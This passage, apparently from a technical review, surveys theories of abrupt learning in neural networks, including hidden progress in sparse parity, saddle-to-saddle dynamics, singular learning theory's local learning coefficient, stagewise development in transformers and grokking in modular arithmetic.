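Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on this task, and in almost all of them the accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose sharply. To measure hidden progress, they tracked the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew steadily throughout the plateau, in a way clearly different from random drift. Plots of individual weights showed that the loss fell only once the relevant weights had grown larger than all the irrelevant ones.

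A rising measure of this kind is weak evidence by itself. Barak and colleagues count anything that helps predict when training will succeed as a progress measure, and they note that the step count would qualify for an algorithm that tries every set in order. Their case against blind search also rests on when training succeeded. None of a million runs succeeded much sooner than was typical, whereas a random search is more likely to succeed on its first try than on any other single try. The time of success also depended heavily on the initial weights and little on which examples the network saw.

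"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" proves that an idealised network, which multiplies k weighted sums together, has a plateau. Each sum covers its own share of the inputs, and each share contains one relevant input. If all weights start at 1, the average gradient does not change the irrelevant weights, and each relevant weight v follows dv/dt = v^(k−1). For k = 4, the solution is v(t) = 1/√(1 − 2t), which becomes infinite at t = 0.5. With 100 inputs in each share, the 99 irrelevant ones add noise of about ±10 to each sum. When v reaches 5, at t = 0.48, the network is still wrong about 49% of the time, although 96% of the training time has passed.

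Barak and colleagues also proved that an ordinary two-layer ReLU network learns the task, but the proof assumes batches so large that the first training step already reveals the relevant inputs. It therefore doesn't explain the long plateaus they saw with small batches. Some wide networks with polynomial units improved from the start, without a plateau.

When a network learns many parity tasks at once, the plateaus can disappear from the total loss. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), the loss on each task dropped sharply at a different time, but the drop in the weighted total loss was 22.6 times broader than the median task's drop.

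### Small outputs and weak gradients

In sparse parity, progress is slow to appear because the relevant weights are too small to affect the output and the gradient towards them is weak. Other theories treat these two obstacles separately.

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, studied the first and named it silent alignment. They tracked the tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input would change the output for another. In a two-layer linear network, the kernel aligns with the target in a time of about 1/s, where s is the strength of the target. The loss starts to fall only after about (1/s) ln(s/σ²), where σ sets the size of the initial weights. With s = 1, reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.001 leaves the alignment time unchanged but triples the time before the loss falls, from 4.6 to 13.8. In a ReLU network trained on 1,000 images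 of handwritten zeros and ones, the kernel had aligned by about t = 50, and the loss began to fall at about t = 300. Both results use whitened inputs, which vary equally in every direction. With ordinary images, the kernel was still changing direction as the loss fell, so the phases overlapped. The phases are also less separate in deeper networks, where smaller initial weights delay both alignment and the fall in loss.

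*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced the information exponent, which measures how weak the first useful gradient is. Suppose the target depends on one direction in N dimensions, and let m be the cosine of the angle between that direction and the network's current one. For a random start, m is about 1/√N. The information exponent, k, is the lowest power of m in the expected loss, apart from the constant, and the pull towards the target is proportional to m^(k−1). If N = 10,000, m starts near 0.01, so the pull is about 10,000 times weaker for k = 3 than for k = 1. A network that sees each example once needs roughly N examples if k = 1, N log N if k = 2 and N^(k−1) if k is 3 or more, ignoring further logarithmic factors. Once m is clearly above zero, about N more examples are enough, so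 for k ≥ 2 nearly all the data go into the initial search. During this search, the features improve little while the loss is flat, because m itself stays close to zero.

### A theorem on plateaus in ReLU networks

Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, proved that a network can find every direction that matters while its loss stays high. The proof uses a teacher, a fixed function that supplies the targets, and a student, the network being trained. The inputs are Gaussian random vectors with d coordinates, but the teacher depends on only r directions, u₁ to uᵣ:

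y = [q(u₁·x) + … + q(uᵣ·x)] / √r

In the simplest case, q(t) = (t³ − 3t)/√6, which has no linear or quadratic part that could help the student start learning. The theorem also covers certain combinations of damped cubics. The student is a two-layer ReLU network whose weights all start as tiny random numbers and train together.

To see which directions the student has found, Kumar uses the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. Here, the gradient is taken with respect to the input, so it gives the direction in which a small change to x would change the output most:

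G = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ]

For f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, the gradient is always (3, 1), which is also the only direction in the AGOP, G, with a nonzero eigenvalue. Dividing f by 1,000 divides G by a million but leaves this direction unchanged, so G can reveal which input direction f depends on even when f's output is tiny. Kumar's alignment score compares the r leading directions of G with the teacher's r directions. It is 1 if the student has recovered all of the teacher's directions and 0 if it has missed at least one completely.

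The AGOP describes the function that the whole network computes, including its output weights, so it can't show whether the hidden units have improved. Networks with very different hidden units can have the same AGOP. According to *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026), all networks that exactly fit a particular teacher with one direction have the same AGOP.

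Kumar therefore adds a refit test. The experimenter freezes the hidden units at a checkpoint, scales them to a standard size and calculates which output weights would give the lowest squared error. These weights have the same size limits at every checkpoint, so a later checkpoint can't score better simply by using larger ones. The new weights never enter the network or affect its training.

The theorem states that, with high probability:

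- The loss stays close to 1 throughout the plateau, which is what a network that always outputs zero would score.
- By some checkpoint during the plateau, alignment has risen by at least 1/2, from at most 1/4 to at least 3/4.
- At the same checkpoint, the refit error is more than 0.399 lower than at the start. It falls from almost 1 to about 0.6.
- Later in the same run, the loss falls below every value it took during the plateau.

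The refit error starts near 1 because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to the teacher's. A unit's correlation with a cubic teacher is at most about the cube of their overlap, or about 0.001 for an overlap of 0.1.

The theorem guarantees only a tiny fall in the loss. For a ReLU student and a single cubic direction, Kumar's formula gives a margin of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The theorem therefore establishes the order of events, but not that the student eventually makes good use of the features.

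Kumar also proved a weaker result for SwiGLU, a type of gated unit common in language models. The result covers a wider range of teachers but guarantees only that the student's leading direction lies close to the teacher's subspace. It does not establish whether the loss later falls.

### Twenty-one teachers

In experiments, the loss eventually fell much further. Kumar trained ReLU students on 21 teachers, with 50 random starts for each. The inputs had 16 dimensions, the teachers depended on two of them, and the students had 32 hidden units. One teacher was SiLU(x₁)x₂, where SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. By update 200, average alignment with this teacher had risen from 0.028 to 0.986 and the average refit error had fallen from 0.829 to 0.455, while the loss was still near 1. After 20,000 updates, the loss averaged 0.023.

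Results for six of the teachers show how much the benefit varies. The gains compare the start of training with the end of each run's plateau:

| Teacher | Gain in alignment | Fall in refit error | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(x₁)x₂ | 0.972 | 0.819 | 0.002 |
| x₁x₂ | 0.972 | 0.769 | 0.003 |
| Sum of cubics | 0.972 | 0.601 | 0.050 |
| SiLU(x₁)x₂ | 0.972 | 0.307 | 0.023 |
| Sum of quartics | 0.972 | 0.133 | 0.198 |
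| Sum of absolute values | −0.013 to 0.727 | −0.021 | 0.147 |

For the first five teachers, alignment rose by the same amount, but refit error fell by anywhere from 0.133 to 0.819. A student can learn which inputs matter without its hidden units being much use for computing the right function of them. For SiLU(x₁)x₂, the average refit error was higher at the end of the plateau than at update 200, so features can also become less useful for a time. For absolute values, the refit error rose slightly, and alignment varied widely because G often had no clear second direction. Four other teachers, including sums of ReLUs and sums of sines, had only short plateaus, and none of the settings tried in a pilot study reliably made the student learn both directions during them.

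None of these runs tests the theorem. It requires d to be at least 16r/δ, where δ is below 1/2 and limits the chance of failure, so a teacher with two directions needs more than 64 input dimensions. The theorem may also need exponentially small initial weights, and Kumar gives no practical bounds on the width or the training time. Even if these conditions were met, the theorem would not cover the SiLU teacher, because that teacher multiplies its two inputs.

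The theorem and the experiments both use exact gradients, averaged over all possible inputs. Real training estimates the gradient from limited data, and the results of Ben Arous and colleagues suggest that a cubic signal is then expensive to find. A real network might spend much of its plateau searching. Gaussian inputs also vary equally in every direction, like the whitened images for which silent alignment was clearest. Finally, the main theorem requires the teacher's directions to give signals of nearly equal strength. Concepts in natural data can differ greatly in strength, and a network may then learn them one at a time, moving from saddle to saddle. (A second theorem allows unequal cubic signals but uses a different refit test.)

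### The role of the optimiser

Kumar's first theorem uses ordinary gradient descent, so hidden learning doesn't require a special optimiser, but the choice of optimiser can prolong it. Gradient descent takes short steps where the gradient is small, whereas Muon, an optimiser for weight matrices, does not. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (Kumar, 2026) studies an idealised version of Muon called the polar update. It splits the gradient matrix into modes and sets the strength of each nonzero mode to 1, so strengths of 0.1 and 0.001 both become 1. If all modes are nonzero, the step has the same length however flat the loss is.

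Steps of fixed length can create a plateau that gradient descent would avoid. With the loss w² and steps of length 0.1, w can alternate between 0.05 and −0.05 forever, leaving the loss at 0.0025. In a model with many weights, the weights can oscillate this way along the strongest direction and keep the loss up while the other directions continue to improve.

Kumar's theorem on polar updates relies on small output weights instead. It describes an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network with Gaussian inputs, exact gradients and output weights fixed at a small value, α. If α is small enough, three things happen in order:

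1. The loss stays within 1% of its initial value for as long as one chose in advance.
2. During this plateau, the leading AGOP directions come to span exactly the teacher's subspace, although the AGOP favoured no direction at the start.
3. After the plateau, the loss falls by at least 3% of the target's variance.

Because polar updates cancel the factor of α in the hidden weights' gradient, smaller output weights make the plateau longer without delaying the features. Under gradient descent, making α ten times smaller would also make the hidden weights learn about ten times more slowly at first. The guaranteed fall of 3% is far larger than in the first theorem, though the network is more idealised.

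Kumar found bouncing plateaus in finite networks, with the loss alternating between two levels for thousands of steps for all 33 teachers. In 29 cases, alignment with the weakest direction was still rising in the second half of training. In three cases with at least 16 teacher directions, this alignment ended below 0.2, so the network had not fully learned the directions it needed.

Kumar tested the cause more directly in deeper networks by freezing every layer after the first. The loss, averaged over pairs of steps, stayed within 5% of its starting level in almost all runs, while alignment rose by 0.38 to 0.53. The loss fell when the later layers were unfrozen during training, and also when gradient descent or Adam trained the first layer. Momentum and the approximation that Muon uses in practice both disrupted the effect in deep networks, so it is uncertain how often such plateaus occur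 in ordinary Muon training.

### Features that the network cannot use yet

A low refit error means that some set of output weights could turn the hidden features into good predictions. The experimenter needs the correct answers to find those weights. At Kumar's checkpoint, the network's own output weights still give a loss of about 1, so the network itself makes no useful predictions.

In classification, features can improve long before the network's own accuracy on unseen examples does. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 small networks to add numbers modulo 31, using fixed-length updates. Accuracy on unseen examples rose from zero to above 90% during a stretch in which every network classified all its training examples correctly and the training loss varied by less than 8%. A readout refitted on the same training examples reached 90% accuracy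 on unseen examples earlier than the networks themselves did, by more than 3,000 updates. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, found a related pattern in several tasks, including sparse parity. The readout had already adapted to the training examples while the representation was still improving gradually, before accuracy on unseen examples jumped.

The refit test is therefore a weaker test of what a network has learned than the interventions on Park and colleagues' image generators. Those interventions worked only because the network's own later layers could already use the concept. A refit replaces the readout, which may be the part the network has yet to learn.

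## Accounts that treat sudden learning as a phase transition

The theories described so far explain abrupt learning by following gradient descent step by step. Another approach uses the idea of a phase transition from physics, where a slow change in one quantity, such as temperature, can abruptly change the state of a whole system.

### What the term means for a network

At 100 °C and normal pressure, water turns to steam. Physicists explain this with free energy, which is roughly energy minus temperature times entropy. Entropy measures how many arrangements of the molecules fit a given state, and water settles into the state with the lowest free energy. Steam has higher energy than liquid water but also higher entropy. Entropy counts for more as the temperature rises, so above 100 °C steam has the lower free energy. This is a first-order transition, a jump between two distinct states. In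 a continuous transition, the change grows gradually from zero, as magnetization does when iron cools below about 770 °C.

Strictly speaking, only an infinitely large system can have a phase transition. In a finite system every quantity changes smoothly, and the change gets steeper as the system grows. A steep loss curve therefore justifies the term only if the change also becomes sharper as some measure of size, such as the number of training examples, increases.

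Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, distinguish dynamical transitions, which are sudden changes during ordinary training, from Bayesian phase transitions, which are jumps in the solution a Bayesian learner favours as it receives more examples. They conjecture that a Bayesian transition underlies every dynamical one.

### Fit against complexity

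A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible set of weights, rather than choosing one, and updates these probabilities as data arrive. After n examples, the probability of the weights w is proportional to their initial probability times e^(−nL(w)), where L(w) is their average loss per example. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes where this probability concentrates.

Classical statistics assumes that each function corresponds to one setting of the weights and that the loss around the best setting is bowl-shaped. Neural networks violate both assumptions. If a network computes w₁w₂x, the weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) give the same function. If the correct output is always zero, every setting with w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0 minimizes the loss.

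In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) measure this degeneracy by the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. For the loss w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so making ε 10,000 times smaller makes the volume 10,000 times smaller. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, and the same change makes the volume only 10 times smaller. A weight with a quadratic effect on the loss adds 1/2 to λ, and one with no effect adds nothing. Making a bowl-shaped minimum steeper doesn't change λ, so it measures effective complexity rather than curvature.

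The trade-off follows from this volume. Settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum explain n examples almost equally well, and they occupy a volume of about n^(−λ). The total probability near a solution is then roughly proportional to e^(−nL) n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The solution with the lowest free energy gets most of the probability. Suppose that solution A is simple and solution B is more complex but fits better, with a loss lower by ΔL and a coefficient higher by Δλ. Then

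F(A) − F(B) ≈ nΔL − Δλ log n

and the learner switches from A to B when n / log n = Δλ/ΔL. If ΔL = 0.01 and Δλ = 20, the ratio is 2,000 and the switch comes near n = 19,800. B's share of the probability rises from 1% to 99% over only about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the wait. If Δλ is 200 instead, the switch comes near n = 248,000 and still takes about 1,000 examples, which is now 0.4% of the wait. The change becomes sharper as the complexity gap grows, as it should in a phase transition.

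The formula leaves out smaller terms, including each region's prior probability. In the first example, a difference of 10 units of free energy from these terms would move the switch by about 1,100 examples.

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on a network that compresses six features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Some of its solutions arrange the features as the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon, which leaves one feature out, has a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and a λ of 8.5. The sixth corner constrains two more weights and a bias, each of which adds 1/2 to λ. They sampled from the Bayesian posterior (the probabilities after seeing the data) and confirmed the main transition that such values predict. When they trained the network by gradient descent, the loss fell in steps while the estimated λ rose in steps, a pattern they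 call "opposing staircases".

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by disturbing the weights. A sampler starts at a checkpoint w* and takes many small steps. Each combines a gradient step, a pull back towards w* and some random noise. The estimate compares the average loss along the way with the loss at w*:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

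Here β is usually 1/log n and sets how strongly the loss constrains the sampler. Without the pull towards w*, a sampler on the loss w² would have an average loss of 1/(2nβ), which gives the correct value, λ̂ = 1/2. On the flatter loss w⁴, the average would be 1/(4nβ), which gives λ̂ = 1/4, also the correct value.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, for which the true values are known. In an image classifier, higher learning rates and smaller batches lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy, although most runs ended with a training loss near zero.

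Estimates made during training are less reliable because the theory applies to local minima, and most checkpoints aren't at one. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that one also has to choose how large a neighbourhood to measure. If the pull towards w* is too weak, the sampler can move away to a better solution. The shape of a λ̂ curve is therefore more informative than its absolute values.

### Stages in two small transformers

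In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used these curves to divide the training of two models into stages. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. They placed a boundary wherever λ̂ briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the network within each stage.

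| Stage | Steps | Main change | Visible in the outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone | Yes |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Uses word order and learns common phrases | Yes |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some heads start attending to the previous token | Mostly internal |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, form | Yes |
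| Language 5 | After 17,000 | None found | None found |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Makes the best guess that ignores the prompt's examples | Yes |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Infers the rule from the examples | Yes |
| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Many normalisation weights shrink to zero | On unusually large inputs |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | The shrinkage spreads to earlier layers | On unusually large inputs |
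| Regression 5 | After 320,000 | None found | None found |

The researchers could therefore interpret a change in eight of the ten stages. In regression stages 3 and 4, the model kept improving on typical inputs while getting worse on unusually large ones, so average performance would have hidden the deterioration.

The match is suggestive, but Hoogland and colleagues searched for changes with many different metrics after drawing the boundaries, which makes it easier to find a change in any stage. They also located the boundaries on a smoothed curve with a logarithmic time axis, and a different axis could move them. Some of the development also crossed the boundaries, since the heads that later formed the induction mechanism began to work together in stage 2, before the outputs or attention patterns showed any sign of it. Hoogland and colleagues say that a causal link between degeneracy and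 these changes has yet to be established.

λ̂ fell in language stage 3 and regression stages 3 and 4, so the networks became simpler by this measure, whereas a switch from A to B should make them more complex. The free-energy formula allows a fall, because reducing λ at the same loss also reduces F, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full explanation as an open problem.

### The changing influence of examples

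Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, derived a prediction about individual training examples. An example's influence on another is how much the loss on the second would change if the first counted slightly more in training. For a Bayesian learner, this is minus the covariance of the two losses across the posterior. When two solutions have probabilities p and 1 − p, the covariance includes the term

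p(1 − p) × (difference in loss on the first example) × (difference in loss on the second)

This term is about 25 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.01. Influence can therefore peak in the middle of a transition, especially for examples on which the two solutions differ greatly, and it can change sign.

Lee and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network on eight items arranged in a hierarchy, using the design of Saxe and colleagues. Training on "dog" helped the network with "sparrow" while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but hurt later, when it had to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" produced a similar pattern. When they removed an item only briefly, the loss changed most if they did so while the item's estimated influence was at its peak.

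This is good evidence that an example's influence changes during training, but not much evidence for or against Bayesian phase transitions. Lee and colleagues chose the sampler settings that best matched the retraining results. They also derived similar curves from the strengths of the network's linear modes, without using a Bayesian posterior, so saddle-to-saddle dynamics explain the result equally well.

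In Pythia models, the influence between tokens in repeated sequences started to strengthen around step 128 and peaked around step 30,000. Very early in training, opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, each helped the model learn the other, but later each hindered it. Because the rise in influence lasted almost 30,000 steps, these results are better evidence that influence changes during training than that it changes suddenly. In a separate small model, giving repeated sequences extra weight as induction heads began to form sped up the heads' formation more than doing so earlier.

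### A reinforcement-learning test

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free-energy formula to agents that learn from rewards. Regret, the gap between an agent's expected reward and the best possible one, replaces the loss, and n is the number of episodes of experience. The proof covers deterministic environments in which the network can represent an optimal policy, and some other environments.

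They tested the prediction on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was at a random location in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. Most of the training fell into three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability wherever it was. Then it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese was on the way. Finally it took a shortest path to the cheese. Across 25 training runs, λ̂ averaged 28.4 (standard deviation 5.7) in the first phase, 126.2 (47.0) in the second and 328.7 (85.2) in the third.

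The increase is large and in the predicted direction. However, Elliott and colleagues picked these settings because they produced both transitions most often. With more random cheese locations and less discounting of delayed rewards, the mouse skipped the second phase. This is consistent with a competition based on free energy, since an intermediate solution may never have the lowest free energy. In the third phase, λ̂ gradually fell while the policy hardly changed, much as in the regression model.

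### Structure from instability

Fuming Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposed a different kind of transition, in which a uniform arrangement becomes unstable and splits. Yang attaches a probe to a network's representations without affecting the network's training. The probe describes the representations as K clusters, all with the same width, 1/√β. Initially all the cluster centres are at the average representation. If the representations have variance v in some direction, the curvature of the probe's loss for moving the centres apart in that direction is

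(β/K)(1 − βv)

When β is small, this is positive and the centres stay together. Once β exceeds 1/v, it is negative and separating the centres can reduce the loss. This happens first in the direction with the largest variance, v_max, so the critical value is β_c = 1/v_max. For instance, if v_max = 4, then β_c = 0.25, and the centres can separate once the clusters are narrower than 2, the standard deviation of the data in that direction.

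Just above the threshold, the separation z approximately follows

dz/dt = (β − β_c)z − cz³

where c is a positive constant. The separation settles at √((β − β_c)/c), which grows continuously from zero. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation, because one stable state gives way to two. Since the growth rate just above the threshold is close to zero, visible structure can appear long after the threshold is crossed.

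Yang uses this delay to explain grokking. In small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 97, β passed β_c at about step 37, but the networks did not generalise to unseen sums until about step 8,900. The delay depended on weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step. Reducing weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 increased the average time to generalisation to about 147,000 steps. With no weight decay, none of three networks generalised within 50,000 steps. This last result is weaker evidence, because 50,000 steps would probably have been too few at a weight decay of 0.1 as well.

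The threshold is a property of the probe, and crossing it is weak evidence that the network has learned a concept. While the centres are together, the best-fitting β is one divided by the average variance across directions. This is larger than the threshold, which is one divided by the maximum variance, unless the variance is the same in every direction. A well-fitted probe will therefore cross the threshold for almost any representation, clustered or not. In Yang's experiments, all 15 networks trained on modular addition crossed it within 60 steps, including the three that never generalised.

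The "feature lottery" of the title refers to another experiment, in which Yang trained a sparse autoencoder on a finished Pythia-160M model. A sparse autoencoder breaks representations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Yang scored each feature by taking the 100 tokens that activated it most and measuring the share that had the most common part of speech in that group. Among active features, the top tenth by this score at step 1,000 of the autoencoder's 20,000 training steps averaged 0.82 at the end of training. The bottom tenth averaged 0.47, and randomly chosen tokens scored 0.22.

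Early scores therefore help predict which features will end up specialised. But the correlation between early and final scores was only 0.41 at step 1,000 and reached 0.88 at step 10,000, so much of the ranking was still unsettled after the first 5% of training. The theory predicts a positive correlation but not its size, and many gradual learning processes would also produce a positive correlation. The language model's weights were frozen, so the experiment covers only how the autoencoder learns features.

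### Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference

The main objection to the free-energy account is that ordinary training doesn't work like Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner can shift its probability between distant solutions as examples arrive, whereas gradient descent has to move through the weights in between. The number of examples, n, may also stay fixed. A network that trains repeatedly on the same 10,000 examples still has n = 10,000 after a million steps, and at a fixed n the formula favours one solution rather than a sequence of them. Elliott and colleagues count the episodes seen so far as n, which is more natural when each episode is new.

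The researchers accept that the link is unproven. Hoogland and colleagues call it an analogy that informs how they divide training into stages, and Lee and colleagues name it as their main theoretical gap. Elliott and colleagues use the Bayesian theory to derive predictions, which they test on networks trained by gradient descent. This is reasonable, but opposing staircases are a weak test because each drop in the loss also adds effective units, and hence complexity, in saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

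Other observations would do more to separate the two accounts:

- Initial weights. Smaller initial weights lengthen the plateaus in saddle-to-saddle dynamics. They don't appear in the formula for the Bayesian switch.
- The number of distinct examples. If the Bayesian account is right, networks trained for a very long time on fewer examples than the critical number should tend to keep the simpler solution, and networks trained on more should leave it. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, extra examples should matter little once the average gradient is accurate.
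- Random noise. Near a saddle, some direction lowers the loss, so gradient descent can usually escape without noise. If the plateau is instead a separate local minimum, small steps without noise will leave the network there.
- Falling complexity. A drop in λ̂ at nearly constant loss is compatible with the free-energy formula but not with a process that only adds effective units.

The last of these has already appeared in both the regression model and the grid experiment, and is modest evidence for the free-energy account. Hoogland and colleagues suggest a more specific cause for part of the fall in λ̂ in the regression model. As the normalisation weights shrank to zero, many other weights stopped affecting the output. This would lower λ̂ regardless of why the normalisation weights shrank.

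## Delayed generalisation in small arithmetic tasks

Researchers have applied several of the theories described so far to grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises to unseen inputs much later. They have studied it mainly in small arithmetic tasks, where they can test every possible input and sometimes work out the exact algorithm a network has learned.

### The first report

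In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on division modulo 97. Here the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0, so 90 + 10 = 3. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. Power and colleagues trained the network on a random half of the 9,312 possible equations and tested it on the rest.

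Training accuracy came close to 100% before step 1,000. Accuracy on the unseen half barely improved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. This improvement was late but not sudden by the definition used earlier, because it took up to nine times as long as the delay before it, and it looks like a jump only on a logarithmic time axis.

The delay depended heavily on how much of the table the network trained on. Power and colleagues measured this for another task, combining permutations of five objects. When the training set held 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make the wait five to eight times longer. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed. With larger shares of the table, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose more nearly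 together. Some operations were too hard to learn within the allotted steps. For x³ + xy² + y, the network did not generalise even with 95% of the table.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and updated the weights once per pass through these pairs (an epoch). The network generalised after about 10,000 epochs. They then worked out the network's algorithm from its weights.

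The network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. A 12-hour clock works the same way. Take 7 + 8, which on a clock is 3. Each hour is 30°, so 7 becomes 210° and 8 becomes 240°, and the network represents each angle by its cosine and sine:

cos 210° = −0.866, sin 210° = −0.5

cos 240° = −0.5, sin 240° = −0.866

Two standard identities give the cosine and sine of the sum:

cos(210° + 240°) = (−0.866)(−0.5) − (−0.5)(−0.866) = 0

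sin(210° + 240°) = (−0.5)(−0.5) + (−0.866)(−0.866) = 1

These correspond to an angle of 90°, which is 3 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c the score cos(90° − 30° × c). The correct answer, 3, scores 1, while 2 and 4 each score 0.866.

That lead is narrow, and with 113 numbers it would shrink to less than 0.002. The network therefore repeats the calculation at several frequencies. At frequency 5 on the clock, each hour counts for 150° instead of 30°, and the neighbours of the correct answer score −0.866. Adding the scores from the two frequencies gives 2 for the correct answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other number.

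Nanda and colleagues' network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the cosines at these frequencies had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss, while removing everything except these five lowered it by 70%. Replacing the values of 433 of the 512 hidden neurons, each with a simple formula in a single frequency, raised the loss by only 3%. Four more networks, trained from other random starts, used the same method with three or four frequencies each.

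Other networks can solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites findings that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism. Among the networks it describes, those without attention used far more frequencies than the transformers did, about half as many as there are numbers. In the two-layer networks of *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a majority vote across the frequencies in effect determines the answer.

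### Gradual change behind a late result

Knowing the algorithm allowed Nanda and colleagues to measure how much of it was present at any point in training. They defined two progress measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except the key frequencies from the outputs. It shows how well the general algorithm would do without interference from the rest of the network.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so this loss stays low as long as the network relies on memorisation.

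The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops sharply | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network's answers to the training pairs came to depend less on memorisation and more on the key frequencies, although neither the training loss nor the test loss showed this change. Test performance stayed poor. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), in a summary of this work, attributes this to noise from the memorised solution, which hampered the general one.

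Steady change inside a network can produce a fast rise in accuracy. Suppose the general algorithm gives the correct answer a score that grows steadily from 0 to 10, while memorisation gives some wrong answer a score that falls from 10 to 0. The network's answer becomes correct when the first score overtakes the second. If the gap between the scores varies across questions with a standard deviation of 1, accuracy rises from 2% to 98% while the correct answer's score goes from 4 to 6, a fifth of its total growth. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) give a formal version of this argument in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*.

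The threshold is only part of the explanation, because the test loss has no such threshold and also dropped. The sum of the squared weights also fell faster during cleanup. The general algorithm therefore formed gradually, but the removal of the memorised answers sped up. Cleanup still lasted about half as long as the wait before it, so it wasn't especially sudden either.

Both measures require knowing the key frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also tried removing each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and taking the highest excluded loss, which gave broadly similar curves without this knowledge. Neither version predicts when generalisation will happen.

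### Competition between two circuits

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms. One memorises the training examples and the other computes the general rule. Both fit the training data, but the general circuit is more efficient, meaning it needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. The network learns the memorising circuit first because it is quicker to learn. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights, then shifts the network towards the general circuit.

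To check that these ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues simulated two lookup tables that competed to supply the answers. Each table's strength was the product of two trainable numbers, as in a deep linear network, so a table that started weak was slow to grow. Grokking occurred when the general table was more efficient than the other but grew more slowly. When the general table was less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables grew at the same speed, generalisation was not delayed.

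The theory predicts that below some critical number of training examples, memorising should require smaller weights than learning a general rule. Each additional example requires larger weights to memorise, but a general rule already covers it. Varma and colleagues measured the weights needed for memorising and generalising separately. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so many examples that the general circuit supplied nearly all of the output. To reach a given level of confidence, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the others did not.

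Varma and colleagues then took networks that had learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on a small part of the same data. If the part was below a critical size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, even though every example still fit the general rule. They call this ungrokking. As predicted, the critical size was almost the same at every strength of weight decay, since stronger decay penalises both circuits more. They replicated the result on several other tasks.

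This is strong evidence that the number of distinct examples helps determine which solution the network ends up using. It doesn't show that weight size is the relevant quantity, because the free-energy account also predicts this dependence. The result is harder to reconcile with an account in which training only adds features.

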